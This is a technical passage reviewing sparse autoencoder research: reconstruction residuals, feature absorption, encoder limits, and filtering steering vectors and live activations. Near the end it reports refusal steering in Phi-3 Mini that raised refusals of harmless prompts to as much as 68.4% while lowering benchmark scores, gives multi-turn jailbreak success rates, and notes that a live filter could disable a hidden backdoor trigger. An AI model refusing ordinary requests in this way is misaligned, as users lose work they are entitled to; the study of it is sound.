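Absorption, which is often listed as an SAE failure, need not add anything to the residual. It occurs when one feature implies another, as the token "short" implies starting with S. An SAE could represent "short" with two active features, one for the letter and one for the word. The sparsity penalty is lower if the direction for "short" also includes the letter, because only one feature then needs to be active. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Chanin and colleagues in which this change lowers the penalty while the reconstruction stays perfect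 throughout.

Chanin and colleagues found a case of this in Gemma 2 2B. A feature for words starting with S worked well overall but did not activate on "short". A feature for that specific word activated instead. Removing the word feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other feature had little effect. Across many SAEs, the average absorption rate reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size and sparsity, although the rate depends on thresholds the experimenters set by hand.

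Absorption therefore harms selective filtering more than it harms full replacement. The letter information moves from p to q, the unselected features. Someone who keeps only the "starts with S" feature loses the signal on "short", even if the FVU is zero.

### The one-pass encoder

Part of the residual comes from the amortization gap, the error introduced by computing all feature strengths in a single pass. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that some gap is unavoidable if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together.

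A ReLU encoder computes each feature's strength from a weighted sum. For feature 1 to come out right whenever it is active, other features active with it must not affect that sum. The weights must therefore give 1 on the direction d₁ and 0 on every other feature's direction. The same must hold for all N features, which is possible only if their directions are linearly independent. A space with fewer than N dimensions can't contain N linearly independent directions. Sparse coding avoids this limit because it solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation.

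The theorem concerns the strengths, and the size of the gap has to be measured. The same paper reports tests on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer matched the true strengths nearly 10% better than the SAE's encoder, and optimising the strengths for each input did better still. On GPT-2 activations, the extra layer reduced the normalised squared error from 0.061 to 0.055 and used slightly fewer active features. Sparse coding had a higher error, 0.070, but used about half as many active features as the SAE. The three researchers say they had not optimised their sparse coding implementation for that scale.

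On larger public SAEs, the encoder seems to cause only a small part of the reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues kept the Gemma Scope dictionaries but replaced their encoders with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step sparse coder, limited to the same number of active features. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part of the residual hardly changed. This probably understates what better encoding could do, because those dictionaries were trained with one-pass encoders.

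### Curved and dense structure

An SAE treats every feature as a single direction, but some representations need more than one. Shi and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Four features, pointing both ways along two axes, can represent any point on a circle exactly, but most points need two of them active. If only one feature is active, at its best strength, eight evenly spaced features lose about 5% of the squared length on average, and 24 lose about 0.6%. An SAE can therefore keep reducing its loss by adding features around the circle. Michaud and colleagues saw this in small SAEs, where the loss kept falling until dozens of features covered one circle.

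An SAE can miss some features because it uses many of its directions on curved ones. In one model of SAE scaling, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature covered by n directions falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features learned grows in proportion to the dictionary's size, but if β is smaller, most new directions go to curved features that the SAE already covers. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million directions learned only 3 million features.

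Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured α or β. They did find one reason for optimism, which is that the SAEs stopped adding directions early when the artificial features varied in strength as well as angle. However, Shi and colleagues cite experiments on Llama 3.1 8B in which SAEs used many more features for curved concepts than those concepts have dimensions. But covering a curve finely enough makes the error as small as you like, so curvature alone doesn't prove that any residual is permanent.

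Dense structure is more likely to stay in the residual. A feature that is active on nearly every token incurs the sparsity penalty nearly every time, so leaving it out can lower the training loss. Some of the evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that SAE error falls towards a constant above zero as dictionaries grow. They suggested that activations contain an unstructured component, and trained SAEs on Gaussian noise for comparison. Based on the exponents that Shi and colleagues report, doubling the dictionary reduced the error by about 3% on noise and roughly 16% on GPT-2 activations. An unstructured component would explain the constant, and of the proposed parts of the residual, it would most resemble noise in the signal-processing sense. However, the constant comes from a fitted curve, and a dense component need not be noise.

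### Massive activations

A good FVU can hide a large residual if most of the variance lies along one direction. Language models often produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, which draw attention to those tokens. In the middle layers of ten models, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. They call the variance in all other directions content. If the component's share of the variance is u, then

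FVU = u × (FVU along the component) + (1 − u) × (FVU of the content)

SAEs reconstruct the component almost perfectly, so it adds almost nothing to the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The content FVU is therefore about the total FVU ÷ (1 − u), where u is the component's share of the total variance. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in the content, so the reported error understated the content error by a factor of about 890.

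Their remedy, called bypass, subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the component, trains the SAE on what is left, and adds the subtracted part back to the output. The content error fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the missing share of the content went from 33% to about 22%, and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Massive activations thus distort the score in many models, but they caused little of the residual itself in most of those tested.

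The improvement probably comes from features that the SAE no longer needs to represent the component. In three of the models, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features for the component on tokens with massive activations. Bypass uses one extra number per token, so Delisle and Tan also tested it with 63 features plus the component. Qwen kept nearly all of its gain, and three other models kept 68% to 80%.

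This component causes a separate problem for selective filtering, because many different sets of features can add up to it and each training run produces a different set. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model. In the worst-affected models, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, so someone who chose features for a filter by this ranking would mostly be choosing features that depend on the random seed. With bypass, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models.

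Some public SAEs largely avoid this problem. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the collections that Engels and colleagues studied, the content FVU was only 2% to 5% higher than the total FVU, so the problem should have little effect on their results. The content FVU was about twice the total in the newer Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times the total in Qwen Scope. Qwen Scope's developers excluded extreme activations from training. When Delisle and Tan also removed these activations from the test data, where they made up less than 1% of activations, the content and total FVU were nearly equal.

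### Dictionaries trained on one domain

If much of the residual consists of features too rare to learn, an SAE trained on data where those features are common should leave a smaller residual. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at similar sparsity. Their residual was smaller and harder to predict linearly, but its nonlinear part was no smaller. Specialised training therefore reduced the linear part, which fits the idea that this part contains unlearned features. Some of the gain may come from the uniform layout of exam questions, which a small dictionary can learn easily.

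Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They left an existing SAE unchanged and trained a second one to predict the first one's residual on text from one domain. The second SAE's encoder takes the activation h as input, which avoids the difficulty of feeding residuals to an encoder trained on whole activations. The second SAE has only 1,024 features, about five of them active per token, and its output is added to the first one's. The table gives the share of variance explained for Qwen-2.5-7B.

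| Text | Original SAE | With the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |

On Russian text, about half of the residual was structure that a small dictionary could express. Discarding it as noise would have thrown away much of what the model represents about the text. Adding such a dictionary changed explained variance on general text (71.9%) by less than 1%. An SAE fully retrained on UN debates explained more of the variance on that domain (85%) but only 51.5% on general text.

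The benefit of the second dictionary depends on what the original SAE already covers. For an SAE from Llama Scope, it raised the figure for Russian only from 65.7% to 71.3%. A filter's FVU therefore depends on both the SAE and the text, so an FVU measured on general web pages is weak evidence of how much the filter will discard from another kind of input.

### Figures published as dark matter

Researchers use "dark matter" for several quantities besides the variance in the residual. Shi and colleagues collect four published results, one from Engels and colleagues and three from Anthropic, and warn against comparing them.

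| Model | What the figure counts | Share left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Variance of activations | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Variance of activations, extrapolated to unlimited dictionary size | 18.6% |
| An 18-layer model | Influence along paths from input to output | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts without a satisfying explanation, in the researchers' own judgement | About three quarters |

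The 39% comes from circuit tracing, which follows how features influence one another through the layers. It counts a path as unexplained if any part of it passes through a residual, so longer paths are more likely to fail. Anthropic's researchers compared two dictionary designs of equal total size, and the explained share of path influence rose from 37% to 61%. The explained share of single steps rose only from 78% to 80%, but the average path shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Raising each single-step share to the power of the average path length roughly reproduces the path totals (0.78^3.7 is about 0.40, and 0.80^2.3 is about 0.60). Most of the apparent progress on dark matter can therefore come from shorter paths, even if each step leaves out almost as much as before.

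A component's share of the variance doesn't measure its effect on behaviour, either. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split the vectors for various concepts into two components. One was a combination of up to 16 directions chosen for their effect on the model's output, and it typically held 6% to 7% of the variance. Replacing this component with another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for replacing the remainder.

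## Filtering a steering vector

A steering vector has as many dimensions as an activation, so one can run it through an SAE and steer with the reconstruction. This filter fails mostly because the SAE learned to encode activations, while a steering vector is a difference between activations, rather than because the SAE is missing features.

### Running the finished vector through the SAE

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B with a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. They built the vector by Contrastive Activation Addition, a common form of the difference of means. Each multiple-choice question appeared twice, once with the letter of the corrigible answer appended and once with the other letter. They averaged the difference between the two activations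 at the answer letter over 290 questions. They used layer 14, where the vector shifted the model's answers most, and a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features.

As a control, they also encoded a vector of zeros. The table shows the strengths of the top five features for each vector, with a dash where a feature was not in that vector's top five:

| Feature | Zero vector | Corrigibility vector |
|---|---|---|
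| 4888 | 89.06 | 95.04 |
| 15603 | 35.94 | 36.34 |
| 7589 | 19.80 | 18.89 |
| 2350 | 10.74 | 11.35 |
| 15471 | 11.84 | – |
| 12695 | – | 22.64 |

A zero vector contains no information, so its features come entirely from the encoder's constants. Four of the corrigibility vector's top five features are also in the zero vector's top five, at similar strengths. Vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, also have features 4888 and 15603 as their top two. These features therefore mostly reflect the encoder's constants and explain little about corrigibility.

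The constants are large because activations have a default component that is nearly the same for any text. On random text, activations in layer 14 point strongly away from feature 4888, and the SAE learned a large positive constant to offset this. Subtracting one activation from another removes the default component, but the encoder still adds its constant.

Suppose the constant is 90 and the encoder's weighted sum is −88 on a positive prompt and −92 on a negative one. The feature's strength is 2 on the positive prompt. On the negative prompt it would be −2, which the encoder sets to zero. The difference between the two activations has a weighted sum of 4, so encoding it adds the constant and gives a strength of 94.

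Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, but lengthening them before encoding doesn't solve the problem. In the example, a vector ten times as long gives 40 + 90 = 130, and most of that is still the constant. Mayne and colleagues found that scaling also fails with the real SAE, because it can't restore a component that subtraction has removed. A step-by-step sparse coder such as gradient pursuit can avoid the constants by using the SAE's dictionary without its encoder.

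This may explain some earlier failures. Mayne and colleagues cite Kharlapenko and colleagues, who reconstructed vectors for tasks such as translating English into Spanish. The reconstructions performed much worse than the originals, and Kharlapenko and colleagues attributed the drop to SAE error.

### Features that a vector should lower

A steering vector should lower some features and raise others, but an ordinary SAE can't give a feature a negative strength. Of the features that fired on positive or negative corrigibility prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative ones. For each of the seven behaviours, Mayne and colleagues also took the 100 features whose average strength differed most between the two kinds of prompt, and found that between 44 and 58 of them were stronger on the negative prompts.

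When the encoder drops one of these features, it sometimes switches on a different one. Feature 14004 fires on negative corrigibility prompts, so the vector points away from it and the encoder gives it a strength of zero. But its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 3517, which rarely fires on either kind of prompt. The vector therefore points towards 3517, and the encoder switches 3517 on.

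In two dimensions, let the first feature's direction be (1, 0) and the second's (−0.82, 0.57). A vector that only lowers the first feature is (−1, 0). Its dot product with the second direction is 0.82, so a simple encoder without constants returns 0.82 of the second feature, which decodes to (−0.67, 0.47). The filter has added a component of 0.47 along the second axis.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that either description could be right, depending on where the vector is added. If feature 14004 is active, the vector lowers it, and if not, the vector may raise feature 3517 instead. If so, a steering vector has no fixed list of features, and a filter chosen on one set of prompts could behave differently on another.

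### Signed dictionaries and dictionaries of differences

One response is to allow negative feature strengths. The AbsTopK design by Zhu and colleagues keeps the k entries with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative. One of its features is positive on "man" and negative on "woman", where an ordinary SAE would need two directions.

They compared designs by steering Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B at two layers each. On HarmBench, a safety benchmark, AbsTopK scored 0.4 to 2.2 points above the better of the two unsigned designs, TopK and JumpReLU. It also preserved more general knowledge, scoring 0.7 to 2.5 points higher on the MMLU exam. (Whether SAE steering beats plain difference-of-means vectors is a separate dispute, in which *AxBench* found against SAEs and Jørgensen and Hansen later found that they can win.)

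*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested another signed design on two small models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. It reconstructed activations about as well as an unsigned SAE with twice as many features. A single signed feature could also steer the model's behaviour in both directions, while a pair of "opposite" unsigned features could not. However, judges in a blinded audit could rarely identify an opposition between a feature's positive and negative sides. A negative strength can therefore affect behaviour without having an interpretable meaning, which makes it hard to choose features by their labels.

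Neither design was built to encode finished steering vectors. Both encoders still include constants fitted to whole activations, so allowing negative strengths doesn't solve the problem with feature 4888.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a new SAE on differences between activations. Each training example is a token's activation from the positive texts minus the most similar activation from the negative texts. The SAE has only 16 directions, about four of which are active on each difference, and its decoder has no constant term. Strengths are still non-negative, but if a feature tends to be weaker in the positive texts, the SAE can learn the reverse of that feature as a separate direction.

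They tested whether each direction had one consistent effect by steering a model with it on 128 instructions. A language model named the main new concept in each answer, and they measured how similar these concepts were. The SAE's directions were more consistent on average than the raw difference of means in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. Some of this advantage comes from selection, because language-model judges had already discarded directions that seemed irrelevant or redundant, or whose effects did not match their descriptions.

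Singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation without requiring sparsity, scored higher than the SAE in five of the eight. Its directions had different meanings, though, and only the SAE produced finer concepts when given more directions. The SAE also needs far more data than a difference of means. Hiramatsu and colleagues sampled 8,192 examples of each kind and trained on 80% of them.

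### Encoding first and subtracting afterwards

Mayne and colleagues end with a simpler proposal, which needs no new dictionary. Encode every activation separately, and subtract only then:

SAE vector = mean of ĥ over positive examples − mean of ĥ over negative examples

The decoder's constant b cancels, leaving a sum of dictionary directions. Each direction's coefficient is the feature's average strength on positive examples minus its average strength on negative ones, so it can be negative even though the strengths can't. The encoder now receives only ordinary activations. In the example with the constant of 90, the strengths are 2 and 0, so the coefficient is 2. This is less than the true difference of 4, because the encoder cut −2 to zero, but much closer to it than 94.

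The cost is that each difference now involves two SAE errors:

raw vector − SAE vector = mean of e over positive examples − mean of e over negative examples

Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever their residuals share. What remains can be large relative to the steering vector, because the two prompts in a pair are nearly identical and so their activations differ little. Suppose two activations of length 100 differ by a vector of length 20, and each has a residual of length 30. If the residuals are the same, filtering leaves the vector unchanged. If they are perpendicular, their difference has length 42, more than twice the length of the vector. Averaging over many pairs reduces the random part of this error but not the part that differs consistently between the classes.

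Conmy and Nanda had already tried this order at Google DeepMind in 2024, in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. They used GPT-2 XL and an SAE they did not consider especially good, since most of its features never fired. They judged vectors by how often the model's text contained words on the target topic and how much steering harmed the model's prediction of ordinary text.

The wedding vector was the difference between activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Encoding both prompts with the sparse autoencoder and subtracting the outputs gave a vector that was notably worse than the original at medium lengths and slightly better at small and large ones. This kept every feature, so the loss at medium lengths came from dropping the residuals.

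When Conmy and Nanda selected features by hand, keeping only those of the positive prompt that they could interpret, the resulting vector performed clearly worse than the original. In another test, they started with the ten strongest features on the positive prompt and added three to five that were active only on the negative prompt. This improved the vector drastically, though they could not explain why those features mattered so much. The improvement is consistent with the later finding that about half of a steering vector's features are negative.

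They did improve the wedding vector by projecting just two directions out of it. They had padded the shorter prompt with spaces, which put two features for space characters into the difference, and these were the directions they removed. This filter left the residual and all the unexplained structure in place.

Selective filtering clearly worked in their other example, a steering vector for anger. The original vector was the difference between activations on "Anger" and "Calm". One anger feature made up 16% of the total feature strength on the last token of "Anger", and adding that feature's direction alone steered better than the whole vector. When the dictionary has a direction for a concept, the rest of the vector may be unnecessary. The wedding result suggests that dropping the rest can fail even for a concept with several obvious features.

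### Amplifying the features that separate the classes

SDCV, Zhao and colleagues' method, also encodes the activations first. It scores each feature by the difference between its mean strengths in the two classes, divided by the sum of its variances in them. It then multiplies the strengths of the k top-scoring features by m and adds back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

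The score uses the absolute difference, so features that fire on negative examples can qualify. It also depends on a feature's scale. A feature with average strengths of 1 and 0 and a variance of 0.25 in each class scores 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If all its strengths were ten times larger, the gap would be 10 and each variance 25, so the score would fall to 0.2 even though the feature would separate the classes equally well. The ranking therefore favours features with low strengths. Dividing by a standard deviation instead would avoid this.

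By the error-restoring identity, SDCV only amplifies the selected features and discards nothing, even though the paper describes it as filtering noise.

With a large k, it may not be selecting much either. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues tried values of k up to 50,000. Their smallest dataset has 290 questions, or 580 activations, and with about 50 features active on each, at most 29,000 different features can fire. If features that never fire rank last, k = 50,000 selects every feature that does. SDCV then multiplies the whole reconstruction except its constant b, and the new steering vector is

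new v = raw vector + (m − 1) × SAE vector

Setting m = 10 reduces the residual's weight relative to the SAE vector to a tenth of what it was, which is closer to full replacement than to selecting relevant features.

Amplification affects a probe slightly differently. Zhao and colleagues train their probe with a penalty on the squared length of its weights. If m is 10, the probe can get the same score from an amplified direction with a tenth of the weight, which incurs a hundredth of the penalty. SDCV therefore lowers the penalty for relying on the chosen features, but the probe can still use the other information.

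### The SDCV results

Zhao and colleagues steered each model on 50 prompts per concept and had GPT-4.1 mini judge whether each answer showed the desired behaviour. Their success rate is the number of additional successes over the unsteered model, divided by 50. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Concept | Probe | Probe with SDCV | Difference of means | Difference of means with SDCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
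| Sycophancy | 10% | 22% | 18% | 24% |
| Corrigibility | 6% | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 14% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Positive Amazon reviews | 18% | 22% | 38% | 44% |
| Left-leaning political speech | 12% | 22% | 20% | 36% |
| Positive tweets | −2% | 8% | −2% | 2% |

SDCV did better in all 12 comparisons, by 2 to 16 percentage points. The average gain was 9 points for the probe and just under 7 for the difference of means. The abstract gives a range of 4 to 16, which Zhao and colleagues kept in the version published in March 2026, but the gain on corrigibility with the difference of means was only 2.

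With 50 prompts, a difference of 2 percentage points is one prompt, and the largest gain is eight prompts. The corrigibility gain had little room to be larger, because the raw vector had already raised the number of successes from the unsteered model's 34 to 48. SDCV raised it to 49.

On Gemma 2 2B, SDCV did better in seven comparisons, the same in four and worse in one, with changes between −2 and +14 points. Two of the four ties are uninformative because the unsteered model already produced left-leaning political speech on 42 of 50 prompts, and every method raised that to the maximum of 50.

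Zhao and colleagues did not tune their method and the baselines equally. For Llama, they tried 35 combinations of settings (seven values of k and five of m), while the raw vectors have neither setting. They presumably searched over steering strength for all methods. The datasets are split into one part for building vectors and one for testing, and the paper does not describe a third part for choosing settings.

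This could account for much of the gain. At a success rate near 50%, a score on 50 prompts has a standard deviation of about 7 points from chance alone. If 35 settings were equally good and their scores independent, the best would beat their average by about 15 points through luck. The actual effect of luck must be smaller, since the settings share prompts and produce similar vectors, but nobody has measured it. Choosing k and m on separate prompts would show how much of the gain is real.

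Zhao and colleagues also tested SDCV on a separate task, steering emotions. Their probe with SDCV consistently beat the ordinary probe across the values of k and m they tried, so a lucky choice of setting can't explain the advantage. The best m varied with k in no clear pattern.

They also tried amplifying the features outside the top k, by factors from 20 to 100, on three concepts. Steering usually got worse but sometimes stayed about as good, so the selected features seem better to amplify than the rest. But the experiment never changed the residual, so it doesn't show whether the residual is noise. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen features would also have helped, because the features outside the top k usually far outnumber those inside it.

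### Refining a vector with feature labels

Statistics from a few examples can't separate a behaviour from accidents of the dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, therefore use the text labels that describe what each SAE feature responds to. Their method, SAE-RSV, is meant for small datasets, such as 50 pairs of examples. It starts from the ordinary difference of means v and computes

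new v = α₁v − α₂v(noise) + α₃v(useful)

Building the noise vector starts with a list of all features that fire more strongly on positive examples than on negative ones. GPT-4o-mini reads each feature's label and decides whether the feature is related to the behaviour. The noise vector is the average of the directions of the features judged unrelated, weighted by each feature's average strength on the positive examples.

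The useful vector adds features that the small dataset missed. To find them, SAE-RSV uses another model to turn each feature's label into a vector that represents its meaning, then looks for features whose labels are more similar to those of the related features than to those of the unrelated ones. GPT-4o-mini checks the best candidates, and the useful vector is the plain average of the directions of the features that pass.

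Like SDCV, this method keeps the unexplained residual in v. It also doesn't remove noise in features that fire more strongly on negative examples, because those features never enter the list.

The noise vector is not the noise in v, however. A feature contributes to v by the difference between its average strengths in the two classes, but SAE-RSV weights it by its strength on positive examples alone. Suppose there are two unrelated features. Feature A averages 10 on positive examples and 9.9 on negative ones, and feature B averages 1 and 0. The raw vector contains 0.1 of A and 1 of B, so B is nearly all of the noise. Their weights in the noise vector are 0.91 and 0.09. With α₁ = 5 and α₂ = 10, the values that Wang and colleagues used for sycophancy, the new vector contains

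A: 5 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.91 = −8.6

B: 5 × 1 − 10 × 0.09 = 4.1

The vector still contains most of B, and it now points strongly away from A, which it barely contained before. Subtracting each unrelated feature, scaled by its difference between the classes, would remove both A and B from the vector.

Wang and colleagues tested SAE-RSV on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for five behaviours, with 50 open-ended questions for each. Their success rate is the share of answers that show the behaviour. They also tested each half of the method separately.

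| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 45.6% |
| Subtracting the noise vector only | 49.2% |
| Adding the useful vector only | 52.8% |
| Both | 56.4% |

Filtering accounts for a third of the gain, or nine more successes in 250 answers, and adding features accounts for the other two thirds. On sycophancy, the only behavior tested this way, SAE-RSV with ten training examples matched the difference of means with 1,000.

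Tuning matters here too, since Wang and colleagues chose four settings separately for each behaviour. For corrigibility, they published results for 25 combinations of α₂ and α₃. None scored below the 86% achieved with the difference of means, which suggests a real benefit. But the average was 90.4%, and the 98% in their main results is the highest of the 25. A typical combination gained about two prompts out of 50, and the best gained six.

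### When a label is wrong

SAE-RSV depends heavily on GPT-4o-mini's judgement. On average, GPT-4o-mini rejected 104 features per behaviour and accepted fewer than eight. If a relevant feature's label is too vague or wrong, SAE-RSV subtracts part of the behaviour it is supposed to strengthen. It also keeps or adds irrelevant features whose labels make them seem relevant.

Adding an irrelevant feature can do more damage than subtracting a relevant one. For corrigibility, the 108 rejected features have a total weight of 6, an average of about 0.06 each. The six added features have a total weight of 20, an average of about 3.3 each, which is about 60 times as much. For sycophancy, the ratio is about eight.

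Even accurate labels can mislead. GPT-4o-mini accepted one feature for corrigibility whose label is about artificial intelligence and its interaction with humanity. Most corrigibility questions ask a model about changes to itself, so this feature could easily represent the topic of the questions rather than a willingness to accept correction. Mayne and colleagues warn that corrigibility vectors may contain this kind of confounding feature. GPT-4o-mini also accepted a feature for agreement and affirmation as relevant to both corrigibility and sycophancy. Using it to make a model more corrigible might also make the model more sycophantic, which tests of corrigibility alone would miss.

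Labels are also an imperfect guide to steering because they usually describe the text on which a feature fires, not the effect of adding its direction. For example, some features accepted for hallucination have labels about misinformation and false statements. Adding them might make a model state falsehoods, or only talk about falsehood more often. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a gap between how interpretable SAE features are and how useful they are for steering, in experiments with several model sizes and SAE designs.

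Hiramatsu and colleagues label their directions by effect instead. They steer a model with each direction, have a language model describe how the answers changed, and check the description against answers to new instructions. The labels still rely on a language model's judgement, and the check requires generating many more answers. However, the check can reject a feature whose label sounds right but doesn't match its effect.

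## Filtering activations while the model runs

A live filter changes what the model's later layers compute, so it can suppress unwanted behaviour but also damage useful abilities. Full replacement passes on only the reconstruction ĥ and drops the unexplained residual e. This should disable a hidden trigger that works through a direction missing from the dictionary, along with any ability that depends on e. An error-restoring edit adds e back, which preserves both the abilities and the trigger.

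### Measuring the damage

To measure what full replacement costs, researchers run text through the model with ĥ in place of h and compare its predictions with the original ones. The simplest measure is the increase in loss, where loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token). KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

KL = sum over tokens of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

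Here P is the original model's probability for a token and Q is the filtered model's. KL divergence detects changes that the loss can miss. Suppose the original model gives the correct token 50%, a second token 40% and a third 10%, and the filter swaps the last two probabilities. The loss doesn't change because the correct token still has 50%, but the KL divergence is 0.4 ln 4 + 0.1 ln 0.25, or about 0.42.

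Neither number is easy to judge on its own, so many researchers report the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with ĥ) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the loss after replacing the activation with a vector of zeros. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) object that zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with that SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

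The two figures are compatible. If the original loss were 2 and the loss with zeros were 12, recovering 98.2% would leave an increase of 0.18. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token would then fall by about a sixth.

Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of active features, KL divergence and the increase in loss both followed a power law in the squared reconstruction error as the dictionary grew. Within one SAE design, better reconstruction therefore meant less damage to predictions. The relationship differed between designs, since TopK SAEs harmed predictions less than other SAEs with the same squared error. It also no longer held when the researchers changed k after training.

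How much filtering hurts performance also depends on the task. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to captions. They replaced its final image embedding with an SAE reconstruction and tested two versions of CLIP on three image datasets. Accuracy fell in all six combinations, by 0.5 to 20.3 percentage points.

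### SAE errors and random errors

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether this damage comes only from the size of the error. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions, and separately with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions more, according to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024).

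Random errors are a lenient comparison, though, because each one is spread across many directions. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so a random error of length 10 typically has a component of only 10 ÷ √768, or 0.36, along any direction that affects the model's output. Engels and colleagues cite two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, in which the gap disappeared with a different random baseline. Giglemiani and colleagues describe Lee and Heimersheim's baselines as more realistic.

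Gurnee's measurement still stands, but the follow-ups change its interpretation. SAE errors seem no more harmful than other realistic changes to h, though they are more harmful than the same amount of structureless noise. Anyone who thinks of e as white noise will therefore underestimate the harm of replacing h with ĥ.

Giglemiani and colleagues also tested reconstructions directly. They started from a real activation in layer 1 of GPT-2 small, moved it in small steps towards a target, and recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest.

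| Target | Average step | Difference from real activations (KS) |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation from another text | 41.1 | 0 |
| SAE reconstruction of such an activation | 41.5 | 0.02 |
| Random point with matching mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |

The KS statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 0 means they are identical. When the experimenters divided each path into equal fractions of its length, the gap for reconstructions was larger (0.11) but still far below the 0.61 for random points.

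This result shows that the model treats a reconstruction as a normal activation, which seems to favor full replacement. The test can't show that a reconstruction preserves the right content, because the targets came from randomly chosen texts and the activation of an unrelated text would pass as well as the correct one. The result is consistent with the loss in GPT-4, since a model can process a normal-looking activation and still make worse predictions from it. The experiment also covered only one early layer of a small model, used ten-token prompts, and changed the activation only at the last token. A live filter usually acts at every token, so errors can build up.

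Activations assembled from randomly chosen features did worse, with a KS statistic of 0.39, even when the features were given the strengths found in a real activation. Choosing features with realistic frequencies and realistic angles between them reduced the statistic to 0.11, but the assembled activations still lacked real activations' tolerance to small disturbances. The study didn't test selective filtering, but a filter that keeps a few chosen features could easily produce similarly unnatural combinations.

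### What feature edits cost

Restoring the residual prevents damage from reconstruction error, but the edit itself can still do harm. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues restored it in every experiment in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, where they tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. To find a suitable feature, they had the model refuse to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They tested candidates from this set on 250 other prompts, picked the feature that raised refusals most consistently, and clamped its strength at 10 or 12. For comparison, they used a system prompt to instruct the model to consider safety before answering.

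| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

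At the higher setting, the model's MMLU score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the low score. The model picked option C far more often than the others. Clamping a feature for Western philosophy could lower the scores further, which suggests that the damage isn't specific to the refusal feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature raised refusals of harmful prompts from 60% to 80% and lowered MMLU from 68% to 59%.

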